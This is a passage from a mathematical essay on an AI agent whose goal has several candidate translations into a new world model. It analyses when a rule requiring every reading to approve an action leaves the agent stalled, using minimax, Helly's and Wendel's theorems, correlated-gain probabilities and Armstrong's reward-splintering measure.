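| First | Action D | +3 | −1 |
| First | Action E | −1 | +3 |
| First | Fair coin between D and E | +1 | +1 |
| Second | Action F | +1 | −3 |
| Second | Action G | −3 | +1 |
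| Second | Fair coin between F and G | −1 | −1 |

In both menus, each action has a veto against it. The coin toss passes in the first menu but fails in the second. Changing the odds doesn't help there, because a lottery between F and G passes reading 1 only if F's probability is above three quarters, and passes reading 2 only if it is below one quarter.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 gives the general condition. For a finite menu and a finite set of readings, exactly one of these statements is true:

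- Some lottery over the actions has a positive expected gain under every reading.
- Some weighting of the readings gives no action an average gain above 0.

The theorem concerns a game in which one player picks a lottery p over actions and the other picks a weighting w of the readings. It says that

max over p of minᵢ Σₐ p(a) · gᵢ(a) = min over w of maxₐ Σᵢ wᵢ · gᵢ(a)

The left side is the best worst-case gain of any lottery. It is never below 0, because the agent can always choose the null action for certain. If it is above 0, the lottery that achieves it passes every reading. If it is 0, the right side is also 0, which means that under some weighting no action beats the null action on average.

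*A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) presents this fact as a theorem about dominated strategies and credits it to Pearce (1984). In a finite two-player game, some lottery is strictly better than a given strategy against everything the opponent can do if and only if that strategy isn't a best response to any lottery by the opponent. If the null action replaces the strategy and the readings replace the opponent's options, this becomes the condition above. In the proof, the gain lists of all possible lotteries form a convex set, as do the lists with only positive entries. If the two sets don't meet, a flat surface separates them, and the direction perpendicular to it gives the weights.

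A second part of the theorem covers the looser unanimity rule, which lets an action pass with gains of 0 under some readings. Under this rule, the agent stalls only if the null action is best under a weighting that gives every reading positive weight. A reading that is indifferent to every action always has gains of 0, so it blocks the whole menu under the strict rule and nothing under the looser one.

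The weighting proves that no lottery will help. In the three-reading table, a weight of one third on reading 1, two thirds on reading 3 and none on reading 2 gives A, B and C average gains of −1, −1/3 and −2, so no lottery over them can have a positive gain under all three readings. But if B's gain under reading 3 were 4 instead of 1, a lottery with a 55% chance of A and a 45% chance of B would pass, with gains of 0.3, 5.45 and 0.15.

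The condition also shows when unanimity is more restrictive than averaging. In the first menu, an agent that averaged the readings would act whatever weights it used, because either D or E would always have an average gain of at least 1. Without lotteries, an agent that required unanimity would do nothing there. With lotteries, unanimity blocks every action only when averaging would also lead to inaction under at least one set of weights, though those weights may be implausible. In the second menu, an agent that is 90% sure of reading 1 gets an average gain of 0.6 from F, and takes it.

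If every action has a reverse with exactly opposite gains, two readings can block every action and lottery on the menu only if one is a negative multiple of the other or one is indifferent to everything. When the menu is blocked, some weighting of the readings gives no action a positive average. The reverse of each action can't have a positive average either, so every average must be exactly 0, which happens only in those two cases. Small adjustments to a smooth control have reverses with roughly opposite gains, so two readings that are nearly opposed will usually still leave some adjustment or lottery that both approve, though the gain may be tiny.

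Whether a lottery passes depends on the sizes of the gains as well as their signs. Rescaling a whole reading still doesn't change which lotteries pass. But if a reading only ranks the outcomes, without measuring how much better one is than another, the expected gain of a coin toss is undefined and the reading can't approve it.

The agent also has to follow through after the coin lands. If the coin selects D, the gains are +3 and −1, and reading 2 vetoes D. If it selects E, reading 1 vetoes E. An agent that applies the unanimity rule again after the toss therefore returns to the null action either way, even though it approved the lottery. To benefit from the lottery, it has to suspend these later vetoes before it tosses the coin.

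*Why Not Subagents?* gives an example of this kind of arrangement, in which David and John can each veto changes to their pizza. David's utilities for mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy are 1, 2 and 3, and John's are 2, 3 and 1. In a switch from mushroom to anchovy, David gains 2 and John loses 1, so John would veto it. In a switch from anchovy to pepperoni, David loses 1 and John gains 2, so David would veto it. Before any offers arrive, they sign a contract in which each gives up that veto. If both switches are equally likely to be offered, each man gains 0.5 on average.

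If the offer of pepperoni for anchovy comes up three times as often as the other, David loses on balance and won't sign. The essay's solution is to randomise the contract by having David give up his veto with a probability of one third. The two switches then happen equally often, so anchovy turns up as often as before and some mushroom pizzas become pepperoni, which both men prefer.

The essay warns that David and John need similar expectations about the offers, since otherwise there may be no probabilities that suit both. Readings of a single goal have an advantage here because they all score states of the same new world model, so they share its forecasts and differ only in the scores.

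### Actions on a continuous scale

Many actions are settings on a scale, such as a temperature or a speed. An agent with d controls chooses a point in d-dimensional space, and each reading permits some region of it. If the regions are convex, meaning that any setting between two permitted settings is also permitted, Helly's theorem applies. Berg, Norine and colleagues (2008), in *Voting in agreeable societies*, state it for voters who each approve a set of political platforms. Applied to readings, it means that if every d + 1 of them share a permitted setting, all of them do. So when a finite set of readings leaves no setting that all of them permit, some group of at most d + 1 readings is enough to block every setting.

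In the one-dimensional case, suppose each reading permits a range of temperatures and every two ranges overlap. The highest lower limit can't exceed the lowest upper limit, because the ranges they come from overlap. Every reading therefore permits the temperatures from the first limit to the second.

For example, if three readings permit 18–22, 20–25 and 21–24 degrees, all three permit 21–22. If a fourth reading permits only 23–26, no temperature satisfies all four, but only because the fourth range doesn't overlap with the first.

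With two controls, three readings can block every action even when no two of them do. Suppose an agent sets the power of a heater and a lamp. One reading requires at least 1 unit for the heater, another requires at least 1 unit for the lamp, and a third allows at most 1 unit in total. The agent can satisfy any two of these but not all three, so checking the readings in pairs would miss the problem.

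If a designer has 1,000 readings and the agent has three controls, at most four readings are needed to explain why every action is blocked, which is few enough for a person to examine. Resolving their conflict may expose another conflict, because the theorem guarantees only that one such group exists, and there may be several.

The same bound applies to the weak form of paralysis if, for each reading, the settings with a positive gain form a convex region. They do when gains are proportional to the settings or have diminishing returns. The convexity condition fails for a robot that may pass an obstacle on either side but may not drive through it.

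Helly's theorem also fails for menus of separate actions. Suppose there are 100 actions and 100 readings, and each reading forbids a different action. Any 99 of the readings leave one action available, but all 100 leave none. Explaining a block can therefore take as many readings as there are actions, but never more, because one vetoing reading per action is enough. Berg and colleagues show that the theorem still holds in one dimension when the scale has gaps. If each reading permits every available setting within some range, and every two readings share an available setting, then all of them share one. The theorem therefore covers a thermostat that moves in whole degrees, but with two or more controls it requires the whole continuous space of settings.

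They also prove a result for one dimension that holds even when no setting satisfies every reading. If at least two of every three readings share a permitted setting, then at least half of all the readings permit the same setting. The proof again uses the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit, because every reading permits at least one of these two settings. In the thermostat example they are 23 and 22 degrees, and three of the four readings permit each. More generally, if k of every m readings share a permitted setting, at least (k − 1)/(m − 1) of all the readings permit the same setting.

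### When the new model is symmetric

The two readings in the valve example swapped the labels of two states. With more states there are more ways to relabel them, and a full set of relabellings also blocks every action.

Suppose there are N outcomes and a group G of relabellings that can carry any outcome to any other. (A group contains the reverse of each relabelling and the result of doing one after another.) Take one utility function u, and let the readings be all the functions that score an outcome s as u(h(s)), for each relabelling h in the group. Adding up the scores of s under all the readings gives

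Σₕ u(h(s)) = (|G| / N) · Σₜ u(t)

where |G| is the number of relabellings and t runs over all the outcomes. This holds because the relabellings carry s to each outcome equally often. The right side doesn't depend on s, so every outcome has the same total score.

The gains from any action, even one with random results, therefore add up to 0 across the readings. If one reading gains, another must lose, so no action passes the strict or the looser unanimity rule. Lotteries can't help, because equal weights on all the readings are the kind of weighting that rules them out.

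In the ring of four identical cells, the agent's current cell is worth 1 under one of the four readings and 0 under the other three. Moving one cell along loses 1 under that reading, gains 1 under another and makes no difference under the remaining two. Moving to a cell chosen at random loses 3/4 on average under that same reading and gains 1/4 under each of the other three, so the one reading vetoes both moves.

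Translations can produce such a set unintentionally. The rotations of the ring gave tied translations because they were symmetries of the old model, and symmetries of the new model also give ties. Applying one before a translation, and adjusting the return map to match, only reorders the rows and columns of the matrices in de Blanc's sum. The score stays the same, which fits his wish that labels shouldn't matter. So for every symmetry of the new model, there is a translation that ties with the best one. If those symmetries can carry any state to any other and the agent keeps all the tied translations, it stalls whatever its goal was.

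That condition is demanding because de Blanc's symmetries must preserve the sensor signals, so every state has to look the same to the agent. A visible landmark in one cell of the ring would rule out every rotation as a symmetry. In a model with partial symmetry, the states fall into classes of interchangeable states, and the total score is constant only within each class. The agent may then be able to move from one class to another without a veto.

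His set-up also limits where vetoes can arise. If every symmetry leaves the agent's current state in place, any action must lead to all the interchangeable states in a class with equal probability, because the symmetries keep the action symbols fixed. The action's expected gain is then the same under every reading, so no reading vetoes an action that another favors. The expected gains differ when the agent's model places it in one particular member of a class, as it does in the ring.

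Vetoes can also occur from a central position under a wider notion of symmetry, which relabels the actions along with the states. For example, suppose a robot is in the middle of a square room with four identical corners. Its goal was to stand in one particular corner, but its new model doesn't determine which one. The right corner is worth 1, the wrong corners are worth −0.2, and the middle is worth 0. Three of the four readings veto a walk to any given corner. Choosing a corner at random has an expected gain of 0.1 under every reading, so no reading vetoes it.

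In general, when all the readings agree on the value of the null action, some lottery passes if and only if a class of interchangeable outcomes has an average value above that of the null action. A random choice within that class has the same gain under every reading. If there is no such class, averaging the readings with equal weights again shows that no lottery passes. If the wrong corners are worth −1 instead of −0.2, the average is −0.5 and the robot stays in the middle. At −0.2, it can go to a randomly chosen corner, provided that it doesn't consult the readings again on the way, since three of the four would veto that corner.

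## How does the risk grow with the number of readings and with how much they differ?

The conditions above determine whether a given set of readings leaves the agent anything to do. A designer who is still deciding how many candidate translations to keep doesn't know the gains yet, and can only estimate how likely a stall is. That probability depends on the distribution the gains come from. The simplest assumption is that each gain is a coin toss, which is wrong in several ways but gives a baseline for the more realistic models.

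### Every gain a coin toss

Suppose there are n readings and m actions besides the null action. Each gain is positive with probability one half, and all the gains are independent, so knowing some of them doesn't help to predict the others. An action passes the unanimity rule only if all n of its gains are positive, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. The chance that every action meets a veto is therefore

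(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)ᵐ

| Readings | One action passes | All of 100 actions fail | Actions needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.0002% | 6 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 4% | 22 |
| 7 | 0.8% | 46% | 89 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 91% | 710 |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 99.99% | about 727,000 |

With 100 actions, an agent rarely stalls if it has five readings but nearly always stalls if it has ten. An agent with n readings has an even chance of stalling when it has about 0.69 × 2ⁿ actions, so each extra reading doubles the number of actions needed to keep the odds even. The number of readings an agent can have at even odds therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions, from about 7 with 100 actions to about 20 with a million.

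The probability of one half matters as much as the number of readings. If each gain is positive with probability q, an action passes with probability qⁿ. An agent with 100 actions then reaches even odds of paralysis at about 47 readings when q is 0.9, and at about two readings when q is 0.1. The second case may be more natural for a robot in a tidy room, where most random movements break or misplace something. But then the gains are hardly independent, because a broken vase is a loss under almost any reading of "tidy the room".

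### Readings that agree

Candidate translations of one goal have a lot in common, because they start from the same utility function and old world model and have to fit the same new one. In de Blanc's corridor, the two definite translations agree on four of the five cells, so they can disagree only about actions that might leave the agent in the middle cell.

The coin-toss model can be far off, as the ten ambiguous cells of the previous section show. They gave 1,024 readings. If the readings were independent, as in the model, an action would pass all of them with probability 2⁻¹⁰²⁴, which is effectively zero. But suppose each action takes the agent from a cell of known value into one of those ten cells. Each cell has two possible values, so each action has only two distinct gains. If an independent coin toss decides whether each gain passes, an action passes with probability one quarter, and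 all ten actions fail only about 6% of the time.

A more general model of agreement splits each gain into a part that all the readings share and a part specific to one reading. If both parts follow normal distributions with mean zero, a single number, the correlation ρ, describes how much the readings agree. It is the share of the variance that comes from the shared part. At ρ = 0 the readings are independent, and at ρ = 1 they are identical.

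Statisticians call the chance that n correlated normal variables are all positive an orthant probability. Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex*, give the formula for equal correlations, which they credit to Steck:

f(n, ρ) = E[ Φ( Z · √(ρ/(1 − ρ)) )ⁿ ]

Z is a standard normal variable that represents the shared part, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Once Z is fixed, only the individual parts vary, and they are independent. Each gain is then positive with the probability inside the brackets, so the probability that all n gains are positive is that value to the power n. E averages this over the possible values of Z.

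At ρ = ½ the square root is 1, so Φ(Z) is uniform between 0 and 1 and the average of its nth power is 1/(n + 1). The same result follows without the integral. The gains are all positive exactly when the shared part is larger than the negatives of all n individual parts. Because normal distributions are symmetric, these negatives have the same distribution as the shared part. Each of the n + 1 draws is therefore equally likely to be the largest, so the shared part is largest with probability 1/(n + 1).

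Here are the values for ten readings and 100 independent actions:

| Correlation | One action passes | All of 100 actions fail | Actions needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 91% | 710 |
| 0.25 | 2.7% | 7% | 26 |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | under 0.01% | 8 |
| 0.75 | 20% | practically never | 4 |
| 1 | 50% | practically never | 1 |

A correlation of one quarter can turn a near-certain stall into an unlikely one. For any positive ρ and large n, Pinasco and colleagues show that the chance of an action passing every reading falls roughly as n^(1 − 1/ρ), apart from logarithmic factors, whereas with independent readings it falls exponentially. At ρ = ½, an action passes a thousand readings with probability 1/1,001, about the same as for ten independent readings. An agent with 100 actions has even odds of stalling with about 144 such readings, compared with 7 independent ones. At ρ = 0.25 the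 chance of passing falls roughly as 1/n³, so weak agreement helps much less when there are many readings.

The exponent stays the same when the probability of a positive gain is not one half. *Portfolio-Size Constraints on Default Correlation* (2026), a paper about defaults in a portfolio, derives the same exponent for any fixed probability between 0 and 1. The probability affects only a factor that changes more slowly than any power of n, though that factor can still matter a great deal at the small numbers in the table.

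### When the correlations are unequal

Real readings would rarely all agree with each other to the same degree, and their average correlation doesn't determine the risk. Suppose ten readings fall into two camps of five, with perfect agreement inside each camp and no correlation between the camps. An action then faces only two independent tests and passes 25% of the time. The average correlation over all 45 pairs is 0.44, and if every pair had that correlation, the action would pass less than 9.1% of the time.

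There is a general floor, which *On the Approximability of Boolean Max-k-CSP* (2026) proves for use in approximation algorithms. If R is the matrix of correlations between n normal gains with mean zero, and R has an inverse, then

P(all gains positive) ≥ 2⁻ⁿ · exp( (n − s)/π ), where s is the sum of all the entries of R⁻¹

The number s is 1 divided by the smallest variance that a weighted average of the gains can have, when each gain has variance 1 and the weights add up to 1. It works as a count of effectively independent readings. For ten independent readings, s is 10 and the floor is 2⁻¹⁰. For ten readings correlated at one half, s is 1.8 and the floor is 1.3%. The true value in that case is 9.1%, so the floor is valid but loose, and it gets looser as n grows.

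Negative correlation between readings raises the risk, and the more readings there are, the weaker the correlation needed to block every action. For two readings, the chance that both gains are positive is ¼ + arcsin(ρ)/2π, a formula that Pinasco and colleagues attribute to Sheppard. It reaches zero at ρ = −1, the exactly opposed pair of the previous section. With three readings, a correlation of −½ between each pair is enough to reduce the chance to zero, and with ten, −1/9 is enough. The variance of the sum of n such gains is n + n(n − 1)ρ, which is zero at ρ = −1/(n − 1). The gains then always add up to zero, as they did for the full set of relabellings in a symmetric model, so no action can pass. A designer who compared the ten readings only in pairs would see a slight tendency to disagree, even though together they block every action.

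### Similar actions, and actions found by search

Both models assume that the 100 actions are independent, but many real actions are variations on one another. For example, picking up a cup with the left hand or the right usually has much the same result. If the 100 actions come in ten groups of near-copies, the agent in effect has ten actions. The chance of a total block then rises from 91% to 99% with ten independent readings, and from under 0.01% to 39% with ten readings correlated at one half. The second increase is larger because the low risk depended on having many actions.

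Agents also don't draw their actions at random. A planner searches for actions that score well, and its chance of finding one that passes depends on how it scores them. Suppose it takes the best of 100 actions under one reading and submits only that one to the other nine. If the readings are independent, a high score under the first is no evidence about the rest, so the proposal passes with probability 2⁻⁹, about 0.2%, and a larger menu doesn't help. If the correlation is one half, the best action typically scores about 2.5 standard deviations above zero under the first reading, and roughly 60% of such proposals pass. A planner that searches for the largest worst-case gain across all ten readings finds an action that passes whenever the menu contains one, but it must evaluate every action under every reading, stopping early only when a reading vetoes the action.

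The correlation between readings on ordinary actions may also overstate how well they agree on the actions a planner selects. A planner that searches hard for a high score under one reading tends to find actions that the reading scores too highly, and the other readings won't all share the mistake. If a robot had only crossed grass and dirt, its readings would agree almost perfectly, but they could disagree about the shortest route if it went through lava.

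### Small adjustments in many directions

Search matters most when an agent can adjust several controls a little. Each reading then has a best direction, the combination of small changes that raises its score fastest. A small move improves that reading if its direction is less than 90° from the best one. For moves in random directions, the correlation between two readings' gains is the cosine of the angle between their best directions, so a correlation of one half corresponds to 60° and independence to 90°.

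If ten readings have preferred directions all at right angles to one another, a random move improves all ten with probability 1 in 1,024. But a move that goes equally far along each direction always improves all ten. The coin-toss probability therefore applies to an agent that picks moves at random, and one that searches for good moves could do far better.

How much better depends on the number of independent directions, d, and Wendel (1962), in *A Problem in Geometric Probability*, answered the question in a different form. He asked how likely it is that n random points on a sphere all lie in one hemisphere. If each point marks a reading's preferred direction, they share a hemisphere exactly when some move improves every reading. The probability is

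P(n, d) = 2^−(n−1) · [ C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1) ]

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n − 1.

The proof is a counting argument, easiest to follow with two controls. Suppose each reading's preferred direction lies along one of n different lines through the origin, and a coin decides which way it points. There are 2ⁿ equally likely outcomes. The line at right angles to a reading's preferred direction separates the moves that help that reading from the moves that harm it. These n perpendicular lines cut the plane into 2n sectors, and within a sector every move helps and harms the same readings. So only 2n of the 2ⁿ patterns of help and harm occur, and the chance that "helps everyone" is among them is 2n/2ⁿ. For four readings, that is 8/16, or one half.

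With more controls, the lines become planes or their higher-dimensional counterparts. Each new one splits the regions it passes through, and the number of regions it splits equals the total number of regions for one fewer reading in one fewer dimension. Adding up these numbers gives the sum in the formula.

*Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021) writes the same probability as the chance of at most d − 1 heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With n = 2d readings, this is the chance that fewer than half of 2d − 1 tosses come up heads, which is exactly one half because heads and tails are equally likely to be in the minority. If readings are added one at a time, it takes 2d + 1 of them on average to block every small move.

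For ten independent controls:

| Readings | Chance that some small move improves all of them |
|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 100% |
| 15 | 91% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 25 | 15% |
| 30 | 3% |
| 40 | 0.05% |

The switch becomes sharper relative to the number of controls as that number grows. With 1,000 controls, the chance that some action is good under every reading is about 99% at 1,900 readings and about 1% at 2,100. *On the probability that convex hull of random points contains the origin* (Tikhomirov, 2023) shows that the width of the switch, measured in readings per control, is on the order of 1/√d, where d is the number of controls. It also shows that Wendel's formula is accurate to within an error exponentially small in d when the preferred directions have discrete components, such as +1 or −1 for each control.

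So in this model an agent can hold about two readings for each independent control, compared with about one for each doubling of the menu in the coin-toss model. Lotteries give a similar improvement on a finite menu. Suppose the gains of m actions under n readings are independent normal variables. A lottery passes if its m probabilities and all n expected gains are positive. These are n + m conditions on m numbers, and reversing any of them leaves the odds unchanged, so by Wendel's count, the chance that some lottery passes equals the chance of at most m − 1 heads in n + m − 1 tosses of a fair coin. This is one half when there are as many actions as readings. With ten readings and 20 actions, some lottery passes 97% of the time, while some single action passes only 2% of the time.

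### What the hemisphere count assumes

*Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls* (Kabluchko and Tarasov, 2026) gives the exact conditions for Wendel's formula. The preferred directions may depend on each other, but reversing any of them must leave their joint distribution unchanged, and any d of them must be linearly independent with probability one.

Readings of a real goal will usually break the first condition because they tend to favor the same actions. For example, "fetch the coffee" is a more plausible reading of a robot's goal than "keep coffee away from people". This shared tendency lowers the risk. *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser, 2021) cites a theorem of Wagner and Welzl that the chance of a block is never above Wendel's value if the readings are independent draws from one continuous distribution. The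 chance equals that value only if every hyperplane through the origin divides the distribution in half, so that each move helps half of the possible readings and harms the other half. *The minimum neighborliness of a random polytope* (Leroux, 2023) proves the upper limit for any distribution that gives no weight to any hyperplane.

Hayakawa and colleagues also measure how much a lean helps. Let α be the smallest probability, over all moves, that a randomly drawn reading opposes the move or is indifferent to it. The number of readings at which the chance of a block reaches one half then lies between 1/(2α) and (3d + 1)/α. The dimension d appears only in the upper limit. If 1% of readings oppose or are indifferent to some move, the agent can therefore hold at least 50 readings before the chance of a block reaches one half, however many controls it has.

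In a simple model, each reading's preferred direction is the sum of a common vector and random normal scatter with a standard deviation of 1 along each axis. A reading vetoes a move along the common vector if its scatter against that vector is larger than the vector itself. If the common vector has length 2, about 2.3% of readings veto the move, and it has an even chance of passing 30 readings. With a length of 3, the share falls to 0.13%, and the move has an even chance of passing more than 500. Without a common vector, an agent with ten controls has an even chance of finding a move that passes 20 readings. Cutting the scatter by a third is equivalent to raising the length from 2 to 3, so it helps the agent as much as removing more than nine in ten readings.

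The second condition can fail in a way that raises the risk. Suppose the readings disagree only about which way a valve works, so that each preferred direction is either "open" or "closed". These directions all lie on one line, and the other controls are irrelevant. An agent with ten controls and five such readings stalls with probability 94%, although Wendel's formula with d = 10 gives zero. The relevant d is the number of independent directions in which the readings' preferences can point. If each reading scores only three features of the outcome, as a set of weights in the style of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues might, d is at most three, however many controls the agent has.

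A programmer may also produce each reading by revising the previous one, keeping most of its errors and adding a new one. Kabluchko and Tarasov's main theorem covers a version of this, in which each preferred direction equals the previous one plus a random change. The changes must be as likely to point one way as the opposite way, and their order must not matter. The chance of a block is then the chance that at least d of n − 1 biased coins come up heads, where the coins' probabilities of heads are 1/4, 1/6, 1/8 and so on down to 1/(2n). With two controls, ten such readings share an improving move 75% of the time, against 2% for ten unrelated ones. With ten controls, a 50% chance of a block takes hundreds of millions of such readings, against 20 unrelated ones. Many translations revised from one original are therefore much less restrictive than their number suggests, but for the same reason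 they give much less protection against a mistake in the original.

Finally, Wendel's count applies to an agent whose present position is unrelated to its readings. An agent that has been acting for a while has already taken moves that are acceptable under every reading. If it continues until no such moves are left, it stalls with probability 1, even with only two readings and a thousand controls. The stall may then mean only that the agent has finished the uncontroversial part of its work.

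### Spread without number

In some cases the risk does not depend on the number of readings. Dow and Werlang (1992), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*, studied an investor who has a safe amount of money and can buy an asset, sell it short or leave it alone. The investor has a set of probability distributions and follows the maximin theory of Gilboa and Schmeidler. As Chateauneuf and Ventura (2009) restate the result in *The no-trade interval of Dow and Werlang*, the investor buys if the price is below the lowest expected value in the set, sells if it is above the highest, and takes no position at prices in between. Under standard expected utility, the investor takes no position at exactly one price.

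Chateauneuf and Ventura illustrate this with an example from Mukerji and Tallon. An asset pays 1 in a bad state and 3 in a good one, and the chance of the good state is somewhere between 40% and 70%. The expected payoff is then between 1.8 and 2.4, so an investor does nothing at any price in that range. If the chance were known to lie between 50% and 60%, this range would shrink to between 2.0 and 2.2.

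Readings of a goal can replace the distributions. Suppose a good is worth 40, 55 and 70 under three readings. An agent that trades only when doing so is a gain under every reading buys below 40, sells above 70, and does nothing in between. A fourth reading of 60 would change nothing, because it is a weighted average of readings already in the set, and neither would a thousand more readings between 40 and 70. But a fourth reading of 90 would increase the width of the idle range from 30 to 50.

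The coin-toss model greatly overestimates how often the agent in the example is idle. Buying and selling have exactly opposite gains, so one of them passes only if all the readings agree. Under the model, the readings are independent, so the agent would be idle 75% of the time with three readings and 87.5% with four, wherever the fourth lies. If the price is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the agent is actually idle 30% of the time with three readings and either 30% or 50% with four, depending on where the fourth lies.

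An idle range also appears outside Dow and Werlang's model. Chateauneuf and Ventura show that, for the class of investors they consider, it appears exactly when the investor is risk-averse or risk-neutral and the weights the investor gives to an event and to its opposite never add up to more than 1. *Optimal Investment and Equilibrium Pricing under Ambiguity* (2022) finds an idle range in a later model of investors averse to ambiguity. Its limits depend on the asset's expected payoff and standard deviation. Dow and Werlang's earlier working paper, *Uncertainty aversion and the optimal choice of portfolio* (1988), defines an increase in uncertainty aversion and shows that it widens the range.

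The number of readings still has an indirect effect, because a larger sample is more likely to include an extreme value. Suppose the readings' values for the good are independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. The average idle range is then about 17 for three readings, 31 for ten, 50 for a hundred and 65 for a thousand. Going from ten readings to a thousand widens the range about as much as keeping ten and doubling the standard deviation. When a search finds many candidate translations, it therefore makes the agent idle mainly because some of them are outliers. Unless the agent uses one of the rules that tolerate some vetoes, a poor translation that values the good at 90 widens the idle range as much as a good translation with the same value would.

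## What happens as the world model moves further from the one the goal was written in?

The odds of a stall depend on how much the readings disagree, and they disagree because the agent's model has changed. A bigger change sometimes causes more disagreement and more stalling, but a goal can also keep a single clear reading through a revolution in physics, or split into two exactly opposed readings when almost nothing has changed.

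### Clicks and smiles

Armstrong's example of splintering is an AI that talks to people one at a time and is meant to make them happy. After each conversation, the person clicks a "happy" or "disappointed" button, and the AI gets a reward of 1 or 0. At this stage, the click is the only thing in the AI's model that the reward could refer to.

Suppose the AI begins to notice whether people arrive in a good mood. This helps it predict clicks but gives it no reason to think the reward was for anything but clicks, so the goal carries over unchanged. Then it begins to notice smiles. In its training data, it finds that the people who clicked "happy" were almost exactly the people who smiled. The reward might have been for clicks, smiles, or some mixture of the two.

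Armstrong would say that the rewarded feature has splintered but the reward hasn't. Clicks and smiles are so closely correlated in the data that anything that increases one increases the other. The reward splinters when the AI meets situations where one can occur without the other, such as when a smiling person leaves without clicking or a bored one clicks at random. An AI that pestered people to fill in the survey might then get more clicks and fewer smiles, and the smile reading would veto the pestering. So the AI can acquire extra readings well before any of them would block an action.

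He thinks most everyday labels work like this. Happy people tend to smile, say they are happy, and have certain chemicals in their brains. The word "happiness" covers all of these. But someone with frozen face muscles can be happy without smiling, and a program can print "I am happy" without being happy.

### Armstrong's measure

Armstrong proposes a number for how badly a reward has splintered. Each candidate reward function r gets a weight

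f(r) = exp( −d(r, R) − c(r) )

where d is how far r departs from the recorded rewards R on the training data, and c is how complicated r is to state. If two candidates fit the data equally well and one is three units more complicated, it gets about a twentieth of the other's weight.

Now let V(r) be the highest expected value of r that the agent could reach by pursuing r alone. Armstrong's measure is

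S = Σ f(r) · V(r) − V( Σ f(r) · r )

The first term allows a separate best plan for each reading. The second requires a single plan and scores it by the weighted mixture of the readings. Choosing the best plan for each reading never does worse than using one plan for all of them, so S is never negative. S is 0 when one plan is best under every reading. Armstrong suggests that the agent should conclude that its reward has splintered significantly once S passes a threshold.

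An agent may still be able to act when S is high. Suppose two readings have weights of one half each. Action P gains 5 under the first reading and 3 under the second, and action Q gains 3 under the first and 5 under the second. The best value under each reading is 5 and the best value under the mixture is 4, so S is 1, but both actions pass the unanimity rule. S rises when the readings disagree about which action is best, while a veto requires them to disagree about whether an action beats doing nothing.

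An S of 0 means that some plan is best under every reading, so no reading scores it below the null action. Under the looser unanimity rule, the agent then stalls only if it has nothing left to gain under any reading, whereas under the strict rule it stalls if there is even one reading under which it has nothing left to gain.

### A corridor that gets longer

The goal of De Blanc's agent was to stand at the right end of its corridor, and a longer corridor still has a right end. Suppose the goal had instead been to stand in the third of the four cells, which is third from the left and second from the right. In a corridor of n cells, the target is cell 3 if we count from the left and cell n − 1 if we count from the right. Under each reading, a cell's score is minus its distance from that reading's target.

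In cells 1 and 2, both readings favor a step to the right, and in cell n both favor a step to the left. From cell 3 to cell n − 1, a step towards one target is a step away from the other, so at least one reading vetoes every step. Longer walks don't help, because the distances to the two targets add up to n − 4 everywhere in this zone and to more outside it, so no destination is closer to both. For the same reason, no lottery over destinations is closer to both on average.

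| Cells in the corridor | Cells where every move meets a veto | Share of the corridor | Blocked cells that are neither target | Armstrong's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 40% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 7 | 70% | 5 | 3 |
| 100 | 97 | 97% | 95 | 48 |

Each reading can score 0 on its own. With equal weights, the mixture's best score is −(n − 4)/2, which it gets anywhere in the blocked zone. Armstrong's measure is therefore (n − 4)/2.

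In the four-cell corridor, the only blocked cell is the goal. In the five-cell corridor, both blocked cells are targets, so a blocked agent has fully satisfied one reading and is one step from satisfying the other. With ten cells, an agent can be blocked in a cell that is not a target under either reading.

Where the agent stops depends on where it starts. In the 100-cell corridor, an agent that starts at the left end walks to cell 3 and stops, while one that starts at the right end takes one step and stops at cell 99. Either way, it fully satisfies one reading and can never go on to satisfy the other. It satisfies neither only if it is already between the targets when it learns the corridor's true length. The 97% would be the chance of starting in the blocked zone if every cell were equally likely, but an agent that has been pursuing its old goal won't be in a random cell. If it had come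 in from the left and counted to three, it would already be in cell 3.

The weights affect the measure but not the veto. If the left reading has weight w, the measure is n − 4 times the smaller of w and 1 − w. For an agent that is 99% sure of the left reading in the 100-cell corridor, the measure is only 0.96. If the agent averages the readings, it walks straight to cell 3, but under the unanimity rule it is still blocked in 97 cells.

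The problem grows with the length of the corridor only if cells further from a reading's target score lower under that reading. If each reading gave 1 to its target and 0 to every other cell, the measure would be one half in every corridor of five cells or more, because an agent far from both targets could toss a coin between them and expect half a point under each reading.

For the five-cell corridor, de Blanc's map partly settles the question. It gives new cell 4 the full value of the old third cell and new cell 3 about half of it, so an agent that relied on the map would choose cell 4. Both readings remain candidates only if the designer might have been counting from the left.

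### A small disagreement can block only a small improvement

The five-cell case suggests that if the readings differ only a little, a veto can't block large gains. This is true in general. Suppose any two readings differ by at most e in the score they give to any outcome the agent can reach. Then an action that gains more than 2e under one reading passes all of them.

To prove it, write uᵢ(a) for the expected score of action a under reading i, so that its gain is gᵢ(a) = uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(null). For any two readings i and j,

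gᵢ(a) − gⱼ(a) = [uᵢ(a) − uⱼ(a)] − [uᵢ(null) − uⱼ(null)]

Each bracket lies between −e and e. This also holds for actions with random results, because an average of numbers in that range stays in that range. The two gains therefore differ by at most 2e, so if gᵢ(a) is more than 2e, gⱼ(a) must be positive.

The limit can't be lower than 2e. Suppose one reading scores the null action 0 and another action 2e, while a second reading scores both e. The two readings' scores for each action differ by only e, but the gain is 2e under the first reading and 0 under the second, so the strict rule blocks the action. If the readings agree exactly about the null action, only their disagreement about the other action can reduce the gain, so a gain of more than e is enough.

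A stalled agent therefore gives up at most 2e under any reading, however many readings it has. Adding readings can make a stall more likely, as the earlier counts showed, but it can't raise that limit unless it also increases e.

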